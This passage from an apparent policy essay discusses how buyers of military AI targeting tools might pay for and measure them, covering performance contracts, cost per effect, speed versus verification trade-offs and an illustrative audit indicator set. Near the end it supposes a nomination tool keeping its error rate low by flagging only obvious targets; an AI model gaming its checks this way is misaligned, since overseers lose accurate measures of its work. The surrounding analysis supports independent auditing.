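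None of this comes with evidence that it improves results. Abbasi and colleagues leave testing to future work, and OMB doesn't report what its terms have achieved. Agencies could learn from their own contracts, but GAO, Congress's watchdog, found that the agencies it examined weren't systematically collecting lessons from AI purchases. FedScoop reports that officials at four of them, including the Department of Defense, told GAO their policies didn't require it.

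Logs produced under such clauses may go unread, so the contract can name the office that will read them and the date by which it must report. Even an unread log is worth keeping, because it costs little and is hard to recreate later.

### Paying for results

A buyer could go further and make payment depend on the results. *Impact of Performance-Based Contracting on Product Reliability* (Guajardo, Cohen and colleagues, 2012) compared two kinds of maintenance contract, using data from a large aircraft engine manufacturer. Engines were 25 to 40% more reliable when customers paid for performance than when they paid for repair time and parts. The analysis adjusted for customers choosing their own contracts, though this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give. Under a performance contract, the manufacturer bears the cost of breakdowns instead of getting more paid work from them.

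Hospitals had less success. A large American program paid hospitals bonuses for following recommended treatments and, in some cases, for patients' results. *The Long-Term Effect of Premier Pay for Performance on Patient Outcomes* (Jha, Joynt and colleagues, 2012) compared 252 participating hospitals with 3,363 others and found no evidence that the program reduced deaths within 30 days. The small size of the bonuses may partly explain this. A hospital also has much less control over a patient's survival than a manufacturer has over an engine.

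A vendor of targeting software controls the result of a campaign even less. Suppose a campaign has a 60% chance of success with a good tool and 50% with a useless one, and the vendor gets $1 million if it succeeds. The good vendor would get $600,000 on average and the useless one $500,000. Most of the payment depends on the enemy, the weather and the commander, so a vendor has good reason to refuse the deal or charge extra for the risk. After the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data. Buyers will probably hear this argument often, and it is partly right when the database belongs to the government.

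Vendors and staff can game outcomes too. New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) found that surgery then shifted toward healthier patients and that results for sicker patients got worse. Doctors knew things about their patients that the adjustment left out. The study could detect these effects because it covered everyone with a heart attack, including people who never had surgery. A military buyer could similarly measure civilian harm and enemy activity across a whole district, so that staff couldn't improve the figures by choosing which places to count.

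Paying the vendor for what it controls is more practical. A buyer might hold back 15% of the fee until independent assessors confirm the error rate, and consider the campaign's outcome only when deciding whether to renew. OMB supports performance-based incentives but warns agencies to check that the metrics are tied to mission outcomes and that agencies can measure a baseline. A price per confirmed nomination would fail the check on mission outcomes, because the vendor would earn more by flagging more.

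### Cost per effect

If payment per result is too risky, a buyer can still compare what different tools cost for each result. This cost per effect includes everything needed to produce the result, such as the tankers and escorts that accompany a bomber as well as the bomber itself. *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects* (Schuh, 2026) gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War, in which 41 non-stealth aircraft attacked eight targets while 20 F-117 stealth aircraft attacked 28 in the same time. The non-stealth planes were cheaper, but the attack used about five of them per target, roughly seven times the F-117s' 0.7.

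According to a caption in the same article, the 41 aircraft pursued one target with three aiming points, while the 20 F-117s pursued 28 targets with 38 aiming points. That makes the ratio 57 to 1 per target, or 26 to 1 per aiming point. All three figures favor the F-117, but the size of its advantage depends greatly on how an effect is defined.

Mouton and colleagues give the general formula as

$$H=\frac{\bar C}{\bar E}$$

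where $\bar C$ is the average cost of a force across many possible campaigns and $\bar E$ is its average effect. They illustrate the difficulty with chess. Giving one side an extra knight costs three points in the usual scoring, and in thousands of simulated runs the knight typically captured about three points' worth of pieces before the opponent took it. It looked like an even trade. But the knight also put the other pieces in better positions, and its total value came to more than four points. Anyone who counted only captures would have undervalued it.

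The same problem affects military estimates. Mouton and colleagues warn that analysts tend to count physical destruction because it is easiest to model, which can make weapons look better than capabilities that work in other ways. For example, a tool that warns planners about civilians destroys no targets, so its cost per target destroyed is infinite. The former officials doubted that the services could agree on a measurable campaign effect. Results also depend on the enemy behaving as the model assumes. The RAND team concluded that it would be "imprudent to mandate" the method for every study, but thought it could still improve decisions. The method is safest for comparing alternatives that do the same job, such as two tools for finding damaged runways.

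In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article published by the US Army War College, Ruzic (2026) argues that US procurement overvalues accuracy and reliability in controlled tests and undervalues cost per effect, production rates and how fast engineers can adapt a weapon. Western programs typically take 5 to 10 years, while adversaries adapt in 6 to 18 months. Ruzic wants program managers to report the cost of each confirmed effect and the Pentagon to pay contractors for confirmed effects.

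The main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles and then crashes into its target. Each costs $30,000 to $35,000, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7% by mid-2024. That figure comes from a party to the war, and a hit rate is itself a measure of accuracy. Ruzic also concedes that the drones are less reliable and that secrecy limits what outsiders can verify about failures. So the evidence can't show that Russia was right to accept less reliable weapons.

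The article's cost comparison is shakier. A $30 million Reaper drone that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, while a $30,000 drone that destroys one costs $30,000. But these are purchase prices, and Ruzic defines cost per effect using the cost of the whole program. In this example, the cheap drone also never misses. At the claimed hit rate, a Lancet costs $39,000 to $45,000 per hit, or $77,000 to $90,000 per target destroyed if only half the hits destroy the target. A Lancet strike can also need a scouting drone, as one did in January 2026. The calculation leaves out the cost of the Reaper's missiles, which makes the Reaper look better, and the value of its surveillance work, which makes it look worse. If the Reaper destroyed 400 targets, its purchase price would come to $75,000 per target, and the cheap drone's advantage would mostly disappear.

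Ruzic's complaint about laboratory tests is stronger than the arithmetic. Maven's image recognition reportedly did much worse in bad weather, so a commander would have learned little from a good average in clear conditions. This supports measuring accuracy in the field, but not giving it less weight. Ruzic agrees that the new metric needs battlefield data first, and would count targets destroyed, missions accomplished and enemy capabilities degraded. Targets destroyed will be the easiest of these to count, but it measures output, and dividing it by cost doesn't make it a measure of outcomes.

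### When speed decides the fight

*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) argues that how well and how fast a side makes decisions will be decisive in war, because the faster side can limit its opponent's choices. If that is right, every extra check gives the enemy time.

The argument is strong for targets that move. Suppose a tool nominates 100 mobile missile launchers, of which 80 are real. A ten-minute check would remove 16 of the 20 mistakes and four real launchers, but 30% of the real ones would drive away during the check.

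| | Real targets hit | Wrong targets hit |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile, strike at once | 80 | 20 |
| Mobile, check first | 53 | 4 |
| Fixed, strike at once | 80 | 20 |
| Fixed, check first | 76 | 4 |

Striking mobile targets immediately, without the check, hits 27 more launchers but makes 16 more mistakes. That is worthwhile if the harm of a mistake is less than about 1.7 times the value of a launcher, which is plausible if the mistakes hit decoys in a desert but clearly wrong if they hit family cars. For fixed sites, like the school in Minab, skipping the check gains only four hits for the same 16 mistakes, so the harm of a mistake would have to be less than a quarter of the value of a target.

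A buyer who accepts Annett's argument should measure speed where it matters, for instance by the share of mobile targets that crews reach before the targets move, rather than by average minutes per decision. Although Annett strongly believes in speed, Annett also asks for metrics of decision quality, including whether commanders can control escalation.

A buyer can put a tool into limited use and collect evidence of results there, for instance through a staggered rollout. Waiting years for proof before buying could deprive troops of a tool that would have saved lives, and the enemy may change its methods before the proof arrives. Ruzic also proposes learning from weapons while they are used in combat, with ethics boards that decide within 72 hours. Temporary permission could become permanent because everyone has come to depend on the tool, so the permission needs an end date.

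### An illustrative indicator set

The example below is for a target-nomination tool that supports the airfield strikes in ALSSA's air-superiority plan. Its limits are invented and untested.

| Part | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Throughput measure | Nominations per day that pass an analyst's check, compared with 20 before the purchase |
| First error measure | Wrong nominations among 400 that passed the check, chosen at random; no more than 12 |
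| Second error measure | Nominations among the same 400 with civilians nearby and no warning in the file; no more than two |
| Outcome measure | Enemy aircraft able to fly from bases near the capital, as a percentage of the number at the end of phase 2 |
| Review date | 90 days after first use, when permission to use the tool ends unless independent assessors have reported |
| Finding that stops its use | Either error measure over its limit, whatever the speed |

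Suppose the tool doubles output to 40 nominations a day, and the assessors find eight wrong ones and no missed civilians. The tool passes, but if the enemy can still fly 90% of its aircraft, the airfields may be the wrong targets, or the aircraft may have moved to other bases. The commander then needs to look at the plan, because a faster tool won't help.

Now suppose that only 25% of the aircraft can still fly, which meets the plan's goal of less than 30%, but the assessors find 15 wrong nominations. The staff still stops using the tool and goes back to the previous version, if that version met the limits, or to nominating 20 targets a day by hand. A commander should agree to this before the campaign, because it will be much harder to accept while the campaign is succeeding.

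Auditing 400 nominations at half an hour each takes 200 hours, or about five weeks of one analyst's time. The limits also allow more errors than they seem to. At 40 nominations a day, the tool would produce 3,600 in 90 days, and an error rate of two in 400 would mean that about 18 of them had an unreported risk to civilians. A buyer who finds that unacceptable needs a stricter limit and a larger audit to enforce it.

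The set also has a gap, because the tool could keep its error rate low by nominating only obvious targets and missing the well-hidden ones. To find the missed targets, the assessors would have to search some areas by hand, without seeing the tool's list.
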